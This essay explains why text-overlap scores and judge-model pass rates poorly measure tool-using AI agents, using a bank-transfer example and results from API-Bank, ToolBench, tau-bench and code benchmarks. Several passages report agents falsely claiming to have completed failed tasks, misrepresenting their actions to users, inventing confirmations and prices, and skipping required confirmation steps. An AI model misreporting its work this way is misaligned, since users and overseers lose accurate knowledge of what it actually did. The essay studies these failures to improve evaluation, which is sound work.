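# Why ROUGE overlap and judge-model pass and win rates are weak measures of tool-using agents

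## What a score for a tool-using agent has to capture

A tool-using agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a bank's payment system, an airline's booking database or a search engine. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a structured request that other code carries out, so a run can end with money in a different account or a passenger on a different flight. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each run. A rule for chatbots only has to cover words, but a rule for agents also has to cover actions and their effects, and the three may not match.

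### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a user asks a bank's AI assistant to move 100 dollars from a checking account to a savings account. Checking holds 500 dollars and savings holds 200. The assistant has two tools: `get_balance`, which returns an account's balance, and `transfer`, which moves money between accounts.

The model learns about each tool from a schema, a machine-readable definition that the developer supplies. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the definition includes the function's name, a description of when and how to use it, and a list of its arguments with their types. For `transfer` the arguments are `from_account` and `to_account`, which are text, and `amount`, which is a number. A tool call is the model's request to run the function with particular values:

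`transfer(from_account="checking", to_account="savings", amount=100)`

To move the money, the application reads the model's call, runs the bank's code and sends the result back to the model, which then makes another call or writes its reply. A single response can contain no calls, one call or several. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema, which ensures that `amount` is a number but not that it is the right number.

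A tool's reply reveals only some of an agent's mistakes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a server reports invalid inputs and violations of business rules as tool results so that the model can adjust the call and retry. If the agent mistakenly asks to transfer 1,000 dollars from checking, the bank's code rejects the call for lack of funds, and the agent can try again. If it mistakenly asks for 10 dollars, the transfer goes through and the tool's reply doesn't indicate a mistake.

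The trajectory is the full record of the run, made up of the user's request, the agent's calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. The environment state is the data the tools act on, here the two balances and everything else in the bank's database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome, in Anthropic's usage, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

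A reference is whatever the benchmark's authors marked as correct. For the transfer, they could mark the single call above, a sequence of calls (check the balance, then transfer), a model reply, or an end state with 400 dollars in checking and 300 in savings. Much of the disagreement about scoring agents is about which of these to use.

### What can go wrong separately

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool, choose the right one, fill in the arguments and put the calls in a workable order. It also has to leave the environment in the right state and report that state accurately to the user. In *API-Bank*, an early benchmark of tool use, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the rigour of API calls to that of mathematics, because a wrong name, parameter or order can leave the user's request unmet.

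The decision whether to act at all is easy to overlook. If the user had only asked how transfers work, the agent should not have made any. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models abstain from calling functions. Anthropic had the same problem with web search and needed many rounds of changes to stop the model from searching needlessly without making it search too little.

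The table shows six ways in which the transfer might go.

| Run | Calls | Checking / savings afterwards | Reply to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One transfer of 100 | 400 / 300 | "I moved $100 to savings." |
| False report | One transfer of 100 | 400 / 300 | "The transfer failed. Please try again." |
| No transfer | None | 500 / 200 | "I moved $100 to savings." |
| Wrong amount | One transfer of 10 | 490 / 210 | "I moved $100 to savings." |
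| Duplicate | Two transfers of 100 | 300 / 400 | "I moved $100 to savings." |
| Split | Two transfers of 50 | 400 / 300 | "I moved $100 to savings." |

Five of the six replies are identical, but the balances end up in four different states. A scorer that checks only the reply cannot distinguish the correct run from the one with no transfer. A scorer that checks only the balances gives full marks to the run with the false report, which may well lead the user to send the money again. Each call in the duplicate run, taken alone, matches the reference call exactly. An agent can also make valid calls in the wrong order. If it checks the balance before the transfer and then reports that figure as the new balance, both calls are valid and the final state is right, but the agent wrongly tells the user that checking holds 500 dollars.

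Agents that fail a task often claim to have completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that compares the final environment state with a required one. The agent said it had completed the request in 45% of the 393 failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% of the 895 in the retail tasks. Advani classified the closing messages with text patterns, which agreed with a hand check of 200 messages 91.5% of the time, so these figures are approximate but probably close. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A score based on the closing message would therefore overrate some models far more than others.

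The share was only 3% in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. That check may keep the agents' reports accurate, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on a single set of tasks.

Agents also misrepresent their actions to real users, not just to the simulated customers in benchmarks. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 679 cases (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting the actions it had performed. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. People post about what annoys them, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do this in general.

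An agent can also act on its own false report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and reported a confirmation that no tool output contained. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. In the bank example, the agent would be trying to pay a bill from savings with the 100 dollars that never arrived.

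In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) set out to count the opposite failure, in which an agent reaches the correct end state improperly. They divide an agent's actions into reading (checking a balance), writing (making the transfer) and communicating (replying to the customer). Only writes change the database, so comparing final databases can't detect errors in the other two. It also misses broken rules. If the bank requires the customer's confirmation before any transfer, an agent that skips this step leaves the same balances as one that doesn't.

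Cao and colleagues tested three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and looked for violations in the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. They found violations, including made-up prices and confirmation numbers, in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. When they withheld credit from those runs, Mistral-Large-3's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.16, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose rate fell from 0.61 to 0.27. A language model identified most of the violations, which is a reason for caution in a report about such judgements, but the researchers also read all 131 affected airline runs and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Their rule is arguably harsh, since even a trivial violation cancels a success.

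*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) points out that task success is a single bit, so even a perfectly accurate verdict does not locate the step where a trajectory went wrong. The runs with no transfer, the wrong amount and a duplicate transfer all score zero, though a developer would fix each of them differently.

### Many correct paths

Agents can complete the transfer with different sequences of calls, so a score that requires one particular sequence would fail some agents that did what the user asked. One agent may check the balance first, another afterwards, and a third not at all. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed order of calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't anticipate.

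Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *ToolLLM* around 16,464 real APIs from an online marketplace. They concluded that fixing a reference path for each task was infeasible, because the APIs changed over time and the number of possible solution paths was infinite. They therefore used a language model to judge solutions instead of comparing them with a reference path.

Their argument is a good one against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, but it is weaker against requiring a fixed end state. The transfer can be done in endless ways, if one counts redundant balance checks, but they all end with 400 dollars in checking and 300 in savings. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines final-state evaluation as counting a run as successful if it ends in a state equivalent to the target, whatever trajectory it took. Final-state evaluation doesn't help with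 a question about tomorrow's weather, where no database changes and the right answer depends on when the agent asks.

Some tasks also have several acceptable final states. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that often span several applications, defines success by a set of such states. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the initial state, *s*<sub>H</sub> the state when the run ends and *S*<sub>G</sub> the set of states that satisfy the goal, then the run succeeds when *s*<sub>H</sub> ∈ *S*<sub>G</sub>. For the bank, *S*<sub>G</sub> would contain states with the two correct balances and every other account as it was in *s*<sub>0</sub>. But the split run leaves two entries in the transaction history instead of one. Someone has to decide whether *S*<sub>G</sub> includes that state, and an agent's score may depend on the decision.

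Designers can also fail to foresee a good result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a tau2-bench flight-booking task and so arrived at a better solution for the user, which the benchmark marked as a failure. (An airline might side with the benchmark.)

References become outdated as the environment changes. Tools offered through the Model Context Protocol can be added or removed. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) changes tool names, schemas and access paths between versions of its environment, which makes matching exact tool sequences brittle. The benchmark instead tracks whether the agent obtains and uses the facts that each stage of the task requires. A simpler remedy is to freeze the environment. Li and colleagues recorded search results at one point in time and built them into their tools so that every agent would get the same results.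 However, a frozen environment doesn't test how an agent copes with a live one.

Scoring also has to be stricter for tool calls than for replies. A single character can change what a call does. If the agent drops a zero from a $100 transfer, it moves $90 too little. The Model Context Protocol recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so `Transfer` and `transfer` may be different tools. Replies can vary much more and still be correct. "I moved $100 to savings" and "All done, your savings account now has $300" share only one word, and either would satisfy the user. Li and colleagues counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returned the same result, and they scored replies with ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap.

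### Validity, reliability and discrimination

A useful measure has to track success, give the same result when repeated, and separate better agents from worse ones.

A score is valid if it tracks success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. As an example of how validity can fail, they show that an agent that returns only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct end state for them is an unchanged database,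 so an agent that does nothing passes.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same verdict on the same trajectory. The agent's reliability is a separate matter. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), as Anthropic notes, and a good measure should reveal this inconsistency without adding to it. Comparing databases has an advantage here because the check is deterministic, which leaves the agent and the simulated customer as the main sources of variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses tau-bench partly for this reason. The environment also has to be reset before each run. If the balances don't return to 500 and 200 dollars, a transfer left over from an earlier run can fail a good agent or pass a bad one. But repeatability alone proves little, since the agent that does nothing would score 38% every time.

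How well a benchmark separates better agents from worse ones depends on the tasks as much as on the scoring rule. When most agents score close to the ceiling, even a flawless scoring rule reveals little about which is better. Keren and colleagues kept final-state scoring and generated harder tasks for the tau2-bench environments, with more varied combinations of tools and less cooperative users. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones.

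Researchers use three kinds of score to try to meet these demands. Text-overlap scores such as ROUGE compare the words of the agent's output with those of a reference text. Judge models read all or part of the run and give a verdict, as in Qin and colleagues' evaluator, ToolEval. Programmatic checkers use ordinary code to apply fixed rules to the agent's tool calls, as in AST matching, or to the effects of those calls, as in state comparison.

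## ROUGE and other text-overlap scores

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that measure how many words one text shares with another. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 as a package for evaluating summaries automatically. A person writes a reference summary of a document, a program writes its own, and ROUGE compares the two. The emphasis on recall suits summaries because the usual worry is that the program left out something the person thought worth including. A summary that shares most of its words with a good one is probably about the same things. This doesn't hold for tool calls, because a call can share nearly all its words with the right one and do something quite different.

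### How ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L work

ROUGE software first breaks each text into tokens, which are roughly words. By default, the implementation documented in Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* replaces everything except letters and digits with spaces, then splits the text at the spaces.

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share. If a word *w* occurs *a*(*w*) times in the reference and *b*(*w*) times in the model's output, then

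overlap = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> min(*a*(*w*), *b*(*w*)).

Taking the minimum stops an output from earning credit by repeating a word. For a reference of *m* tokens and an output of *n* tokens,

recall *R* = overlap / *m*, precision *P* = overlap / *n*, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Recall falls when the output leaves words out, and precision falls when it adds words. F1 is high only if both are.

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but replaces the overlap with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "I moved $100 to savings" and the output is "I have now moved $100 to savings", all five reference words appear in order, so recall is 5/5. The output has seven words, so precision is 5/7, and F1 is 0.83.

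### Three versions of one transfer

Suppose a benchmark scored the bank transfer this way, with the two account arguments shortened to `from` and `to`. The reference, `transfer(from=checking, to=savings, amount=100)`, becomes seven tokens: transfer, from, checking, to, savings, amount, 100. Each call in the table also has seven tokens, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal.

| Call | Effect | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
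|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer(amount=100, to=savings, from=checking)` | Same as the reference | 7/7 = 1.00 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| `transfer(from=savings, to=checking, amount=100)` | Moves $100 the wrong way | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| `transfer(from=checking, to=savings, amount=1000)` | Requests ten times too much | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

ROUGE-L puts the only correct call last. Any threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the reversed payment and the tenfold one. ROUGE-1 ignores order, so it gives the correct call full marks, but it gives the reversed payment full marks too. (AST matching, which compares each argument with its permitted values, accepts the first call and rejects the other two.)

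Splitting the call into words removes the equals signs, which show which value belongs to which argument. Only word order is left to indicate this, and it does so poorly. Reordering the named arguments doesn't change what the bank does, but swapping the accounts so that the wrong one goes with `from` matters a great deal. ROUGE-L penalises both changes, and in this case it penalises the harmless one more.

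Every token also has the same weight. The value `100` counts as much as the word `amount`, which every valid call to this tool must contain. An otherwise perfect call of *n* tokens with one wrong value therefore scores (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the longer the call, the less a mistake lowers the score. The developer's choice of names also affects the score. With the original names `from_account` and `to_account`, the reference has nine tokens instead of seven, and the score for the tenfold transfer rises from 0.86 to 0.89. A transfer of −100 dollars scores 1.0 because the scorer ignores the minus sign, which is neither a letter nor a digit.

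A benchmark could list all six orders of the arguments as references and take the best score, an option that Lightning AI's software offers. The reordered call would then score 1.0, but the reversed call would still score 0.71 and the tenfold one 0.86. The benchmark would have to require a score of 1.0 to be sure of rejecting such errors. It would then be an unreliable check for an exact match with a list of permitted calls, because it would still miss the minus sign.

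### Calls and replies in API-Bank

Li and colleagues used ROUGE-L in API-Bank only to score replies, though the benchmark is sometimes said to have scored tool calls with it. They judged calls by their effects and results, so the reordered transfer would pass and the other two would fail. The benchmark had 73 working tools and 314 dialogues with 753 calls, which annotators wrote by hand.

The tasks had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model already knew which tools it had. At the next, it had to find the right tool with a search function before calling it, and at the hardest it had to plan, find and call several tools in a row. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are long out of date, but we can still learn something about the two scores from their results. Lynx-7B is a small model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose.

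| Model | Correct calls | ROUGE-L of replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.24% | 0.3910 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.16% | 0.4267 |
| Lynx-7B | 39.58% | 0.3794 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 16.42% | 0.2191 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.19% | 0.0318 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.57% | 0.0814 |

GPT-4 made correct calls 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but its replies overlapped less with the references. GPT-3 Davinci made almost no correct calls, fewer than Alpaca-7B, but had a higher ROUGE-L score. On the easiest tasks, Lynx-7B had a higher ROUGE-L score than GPT-4 (0.4332 against 0.3691), although its rate of correct calls was 14 percentage points lower. Both measures did place the top three models above the bottom three, and on the hardest tasks GPT-4 led GPT-3.5-turbo on both. ROUGE-L therefore separated strong models from weak ones but could not reliably rank models that were closer together.

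These results show that a developer can't use reply overlap as a stand-in for call correctness. ROUGE-L scored only the replies, so the results don't show that it misjudged any calls. Li and colleagues tested calls and replies with separate prompts, so the two columns measure different outputs. GPT-3.5-turbo may have written better replies, or GPT-4's replies may have been longer, which would lower precision.

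Checking the calls also let Li and colleagues sort the failures by type. In about 68% of GPT-4's errors, it failed to find the right tool with the search function. Another 18% were calls that the system couldn't parse, because GPT-4 sometimes made several calls at once against its instructions. A developer can act on both findings, but can't tell what to fix from an average ROUGE-L of 0.39.

### Evidence from computer programs

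Researchers who study code generation have compared overlap with correctness on the same outputs, which API-Bank did not do. Programs resemble tool calls in that their text matters mainly for what happens when a computer runs it. The overlap score in most of this work is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. BLEU compares *n*-grams, which are runs of consecutive tokens, usually of lengths one to four. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the formula as

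BLEU = BP × exp(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> log *p*<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of the output's runs of length *k* that also occur in the reference, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight given to that length. BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Without it, a model could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

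Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared BLEU with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check what it returns. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They had OpenAI's Codex model write many solutions to each problem and scored each one with BLEU against a reference. When they plotted the scores for four randomly chosen problems, the distributions for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably, and incorrect solutions often scored higher than correct ones.

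The unit tests are unlikely to explain this. Although a program can pass all its tests (an average of 7.7 per problem) and still contain a bug, a program that fails a test certainly behaves differently from the reference on at least one input. BLEU gave many of these failing programs high scores. Chen and colleagues also argue that the set of programs equivalent to a reference is too large and complex for any method based on matching text. Agent benchmarks face a similar difficulty when many different sequences of calls complete the same task.

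*VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, though it plotted only two tasks. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) examined CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares programs' syntax and data flow. Of 100 programs that ChatGPT wrote from descriptions using the researchers' best prompt, only 31 did the same thing as the reference. For translations from C# to Java, the figure was 59 out of 100. The researchers concluded that a high CodeBLEU score doesn't necessarily mean that two programs do the same thing. This is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues', because it doesn't compare the scores of correct and incorrect programs. The researchers also blamed some of the failures on vague descriptions.

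Text metrics can be checked against human judgement as well as unit tests. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) published expert ratings of statistical programs that three language models wrote for 207 tasks, partly so that other researchers could make this comparison.

The analogy between programs and tool calls is imperfect. A program that sorts a list can be written in far more ways than a call that makes a particular transfer. Overlap scores should therefore reject fewer correct calls than correct programs, at least when the benchmark fixes the order of the arguments. Wrong values are probably a bigger problem for calls than for programs, since values are most of what remains in a call once the function and argument names are right.

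### Overlap on API calls and sequences

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, applied BLEU to API calls themselves. They took GitHub code that used 3,000 library functions in Python and 3,000 in Java, hid either the function's name or its arguments, and had three models fill in the hidden part. The calls came from ordinary programs, but they have the same form as an agent's tool calls.

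For Python function names, GitHub Copilot had a higher BLEU score than StarCoder (88.3 against 84.6) but matched the human programmer's choice less often (63.7% against 75.6%). The same happened with Python arguments. For Java function names, StarCoder had a BLEU score of 81.2 but matched the programmer's choice only 44.3% of the time.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. BLEU can count surrounding code that the model didn't have to get right, whereas exact match covers only the hidden part. Exact match is also a lower bound on correctness because it counts valid alternatives as misses, and Copilot may have produced more of these alternatives. The two scores disagreed about Copilot and StarCoder in both Python tests, but they ranked all three models in the same order in both Java tests.

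Zhuo and colleagues describe an error in which a single extra word breaks a call. The correct code was `res.getStringArray(R.array.navigation_main_titles)`, but the model made up the name `navigation_main_menu_titles`. ROUGE-L would give the model's call 0.93, since it contains all seven tokens of the reference and only one extra.

Other researchers have applied overlap to sequences of calls, treating each whole call as a word. *Deep API Learning* (2016) used BLEU to compare generated sequences of API calls with sequences from human-written code. In its worked example, the reference is a-b-c-d-e and the model's sequence is a-c-d-b, which omits one call and misplaces another. With runs of up to four calls, its formula gives about 0.42. Whether that score is too high depends on what the calls do. If `e` makes a payment and the other calls only prepare for it, the agent has not completed the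 task.

The same formula adds one to each count so that the score doesn't drop to zero when the texts share no long runs of words. Applied to the words of the three transfers, it gives 0.37 for the reordered call, 0.35 for the reversed payment and 0.84 for the payment of ten times the amount. BLEU therefore scores the correct call only slightly above the reversed payment and far below the one with the wrong amount.

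*API-BLEND* (2024) used the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but on lists of API names instead of words. This makes much more sense, because the order of arguments no longer affects the score, while the order of calls, which often matters, still does. But comparing only names ignores argument values. Each of the three transfers is a single call to `transfer`, so all three match the reference perfectly. *API-BLEND* reports a separate F1 score for parameters, which should reflect errors in the arguments.

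Some benchmarks do not score argument values at all. *m&m's* (2024) compares a plan's tools and argument names with those in the reference, so it too would score the three transfers identically on these measures. RestBench is built on the APIs of a film database and Spotify. According to *GOAT* (2025), it counts an agent's path as correct if the path contains the reference calls in the right order, whatever their parameters. Human evaluators decide whether the output met the user's request.

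### Is overlap good enough for replies?

Developers have better reasons to use overlap scores on replies than on tool calls, because a reply can't move money and there's often no database entry to compare it with. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building and testing agents, scores calls and replies separately, much as API-Bank did. According to its *Evaluation Criteria*, one score compares the agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls, and another uses ROUGE-1 to compare the final reply with an expected reply.

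Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* describes ROUGE-1 as "Fast, deterministic, free", but warns that the score fails when an agent phrases the same idea differently, for example "Money returned" instead of "Refunded". In the tutorial's sample run, a developer records an agent refunding a damaged order, then runs the same agent again on the same request. The second run makes the expected tool calls and scores 1.0 for them. Its reply correctly reports the $35 refund, but its ROUGE-1 score against the recorded reply is only 0.558. That is just above the tutorial's threshold of 0.5, and it would fail the threshold of 0.8 that ADK's documentation uses as an example.

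Overlap is too strict about wording, and it doesn't make up for this by being strict about facts. Earlier, "I have now moved $100 to savings" scored 0.83 against "I moved $100 to savings". The same reply with "not" in place of "now" still scores 0.83 and passes even the stricter threshold. "All done, your savings account now has $300" is true after a correct transfer but gets an F1 of 0.15. An agent that makes no transfer but replies "I moved $100 to savings" scores 1.0.

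ROUGE scores also depend on where the references come from. *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (2024) used verified ChatGPT runs as references. A high ROUGE-L score there partly reflects how much a model writes like ChatGPT, which most users of an agent don't care about.

ROUGE always gives the same score when run on the same text with the same software and settings, which is an advantage over a judge model. But according to Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), another implementation, some Python versions give different results from Lin's original script. ROUGE-L also comes in two forms, one that treats the text as a single sequence and another that compares it sentence by sentence. Users can also choose whether to strip word endings such as "-ing" before comparing. Scores from two papers are comparable only if these choices match.

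The original script could also ignore about 600 common words, including numbers and the names of days and months. Ignoring numbers and dates may do little harm when comparing news summaries, but they are often the most important part of a booking agent's reply. Google left the option out of its package, partly for that reason.

ADK also offers a judge model for scoring replies, described as "a more sophisticated alternative." The judge checks several times whether the reply means the same as the reference, and ADK takes the majority vote. This should handle paraphrase much better than ROUGE-1, but it costs more and is less repeatable.

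### Embedding similarity

Embedding-based scores are meant to handle paraphrase with fewer resources. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for tokens with related meanings, so "refunded" and "returned" can count as close. CodeBERTScore, a version for code, finds the most similar reference token for each output token and averages these similarities to get precision, *P*. It then matches each reference token to the output in the same way to get recall, *R*. Zhuo and colleagues combined them as 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight.

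This helps with wording but not much with values. The numbers 100 and 1,000 occur in similar contexts, as do the words "checking" and "savings", so a model will probably give each pair similar vectors. The score is still an average over tokens, so one wrong value in a long call has little effect. The reversed payment contains the same tokens as the reference, so it can lose marks only if the vectors reflect which account comes after `from`.

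Zhuo and colleagues' results for Python arguments fit this reasoning. CodeBERTScore ranked Copilot first with 93.0, StarCoder second with 92.8 and Qwen2.5-Coder last with 91.1. Exact match reversed the order, with Qwen2.5-Coder at 80.2%, StarCoder at 77.1% and Copilot at 65.2%. The spread was 15 points on exact match but less than two on CodeBERTScore. The earlier caution about exact match applies here too, and the order wasn't fully reversed in the other three results, which cover function names and Java. But in a bank transfer, most of the danger lies in the arguments. Zhuo and colleagues note that CodeBERTScore can also err the other way, by giving too low a score to an equivalent function that looks different.

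### Where ROUGE-L persists

Tool-use benchmarks have mostly used ROUGE-L as a secondary score for replies. *ModelScope-Agent* (2023) checked whether the agent chose the right API and introduced an argument F1 score that distinguishes correct arguments with wrong values from those with right values. It used ROUGE-L only to compare the reply with a reference answer. *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* used the same metrics on Qin and colleagues' ToolBench benchmark. It compared each step with a stored reference because live APIs often broke down, which made comparisons between agents unfair.

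That setup is still used in EvalScope, a software package for evaluating language models. EvalScope's *ToolBench* page lists ROUGE-L among the five scores in its report, but recommends focusing on three others: exact matches of tool names and parameters, hallucination rate, and the F1 score for tool calls. *GOAT* also lists ROUGE as an official metric for one of its benchmarks, alongside the correctness of calls.

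*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) used API-Bank but dropped ROUGE and reported only whether the calls were correct. Its method has a model check an agent's code before the code runs, because many of the errors it targets produce no error message. In one example, an agent looking for a hotel without a pool passes "-pool" as a preference. The booking tool has no such option, but the code would run anyway.

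## Pass rates given by a judge model

The pass rate is the share of tasks that a judge model marks as completed. The judge can treat "Money returned" and "Refunded" as equivalent, and it can assess an agent's tool calls as well as its reply. Qin and colleagues made the pass rate one of the two scores in their benchmark, ToolBench, after ruling out fixed reference paths as infeasible and human evaluation as too slow.

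Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write the tasks by giving it the documentation for a few APIs at a time and asking for requests that would need them. One example in their prompt is a request for cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten after Kobe, plus a hotel for the kitten's party. They didn't check whether the tools could fulfil the requests, so the judge had to assess that too.

The judge was also ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k). ChatGPT had produced the solutions used to train ToolLLaMA, Qin and colleagues' own agent model, and was one of the agents ToolLLaMA was compared with. A single blind spot in ChatGPT could therefore affect the tasks, the agents and the scores.

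### ToolEval's rules

The judge, ToolEval, first classifies the task as solvable or unsolvable. A task is solvable if, for example, at least one of the tools might help with it. It is unsolvable if none of the tools is relevant or the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. The run's label then depends on whether the agent ended it by calling the function that submits a final answer or the one that gives up.

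| Solvability verdict | How the run ended | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | The answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The agent tried all the tools, got nothing useful, and gave up or submitted an answer that didn't resolve the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The agent gave up after only a few calls, or after getting useful information | Fail |
| Solvable | The tools gave useful information, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
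| Solvable | The judge can't determine whether the answer resolves the request | Unsure |
| Unsolvable | The agent gave up or refused | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The answer resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The agent made up a result | Fail |

ToolEval labels each run at least four times and takes the majority label, which reduces random errors but not errors the judge makes consistently.

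The rules sensibly avoid penalizing an agent for a broken tool or for refusing an impossible request. But they count these excusable failures as passes, along with completed tasks. If the bank's `transfer` function is down and the agent says so after trying everything, ToolEval passes the run although no money has moved. With a pass rate of 60%, fewer than 60% of users may have got what they asked for.

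The rules also make the result depend heavily on whether the judge considers the task solvable. If an agent gives up immediately, it fails when the judge considers the task solvable, but the same response passes when the judge doesn't.

### The same 200 tasks, scored six times

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how stable these scores were in *StableToolBench*. They describe a looser scoring procedure than the rules above. If a task is unsolvable, the run passes no matter what the agent answered, so even a made-up result gets credit. If the task is solvable but the judge is unsure about the answer, the run passes or fails at random. If the judge is unsure whether the task is solvable, the run passes if the answer solves it and otherwise passes or fails at random.

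In February 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo ran as an agent on 200 ToolBench tasks, three times with each of two methods. In the step-by-step method, the agent follows a single path from start to finish. In tree search, it can abandon a path that isn't working and go back to try another.

| Method | Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
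| Step by step | 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Step by step | 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Tree search | 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Tree search | 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Tree search | 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

Going by the pass rates, tree search looks much better. But the judge found that it solved hardly any more tasks, 17 to 22 out of 200 compared with 16 to 20. What changed was the number of tasks that the judge called unsolvable, which roughly doubled even though the tasks were the same. On average, tree search got 14.8 percentage points more in automatic passes, and its total lead was 16.7 points. (Some of those tasks might have passed anyway, so 14.8 points is the most that the solvability verdicts can explain.)

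Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a doubling that appears in all three runs. Something about the tree-search runs probably influenced the verdicts. Those runs may contain more failed attempts, which could make a task look impossible to the judge, but Guo and colleagues don't test this.

With automatic passes, an agent that gives up on every task would score at least 11.5% in the first step-by-step run and at least 34% in the first tree-search run. The agent that returned only empty responses on tau-bench benefited from the same weakness. In ToolBench, though, the score for giving up also depends on which tasks the judge model happens to label impossible, because nobody had fixed which ones were.

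The published figures don't fully fit the scoring procedure. In the first step-by-step run, the 23 unsolvable tasks, 19 solved answers and 20 unsure labels could produce at most 62 passes (31%), even if every random decision counted as a pass, but the published pass rate is 33%. The labels and the pass rates may come from separate rounds of voting.

Qin and colleagues' original scores also probably didn't include automatic passes on this scale. On the same group of tasks, they reported a pass rate of 5.5% for Claude 2 working step by step and zero for two weaker models. Either their scoring was stricter than later described, or their judge called far fewer tasks unsolvable.

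### Why the scores fell

Guo and colleagues also compared the pass rates that Qin and colleagues had reported for these tasks with the ones they got themselves.

| Agent | Reported | Reproduced | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 41.5% | 35.2% | −15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tree search | 54.5% | 53.2% | −2% |
| ToolLLaMA, step by step | 25.0% | 15.0% | −40% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 57.0% | 34.0% | −40% |

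Guo and colleagues report the first change as −32.5%, which doesn't match their own scores. With tree search, ToolLLaMA went from 2.5 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 19 points behind, so a developer choosing between them would have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets of results.

An unstable judge is one possible reason. Another is that many of the APIs had stopped working. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of the 16,464 APIs, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, while 6.4% failed because they lacked authorisation and 49.2% failed for other reasons.

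The 44.4% figure makes the marketplace look worse than it was. More than half of the calls in the last group failed because the benchmark's own software had processed the API documentation incorrectly. Guo and colleagues later fixed these errors. Without them, the success rate could have reached about 70%. Guo and colleagues couldn't find or connect to about 18% of the APIs.

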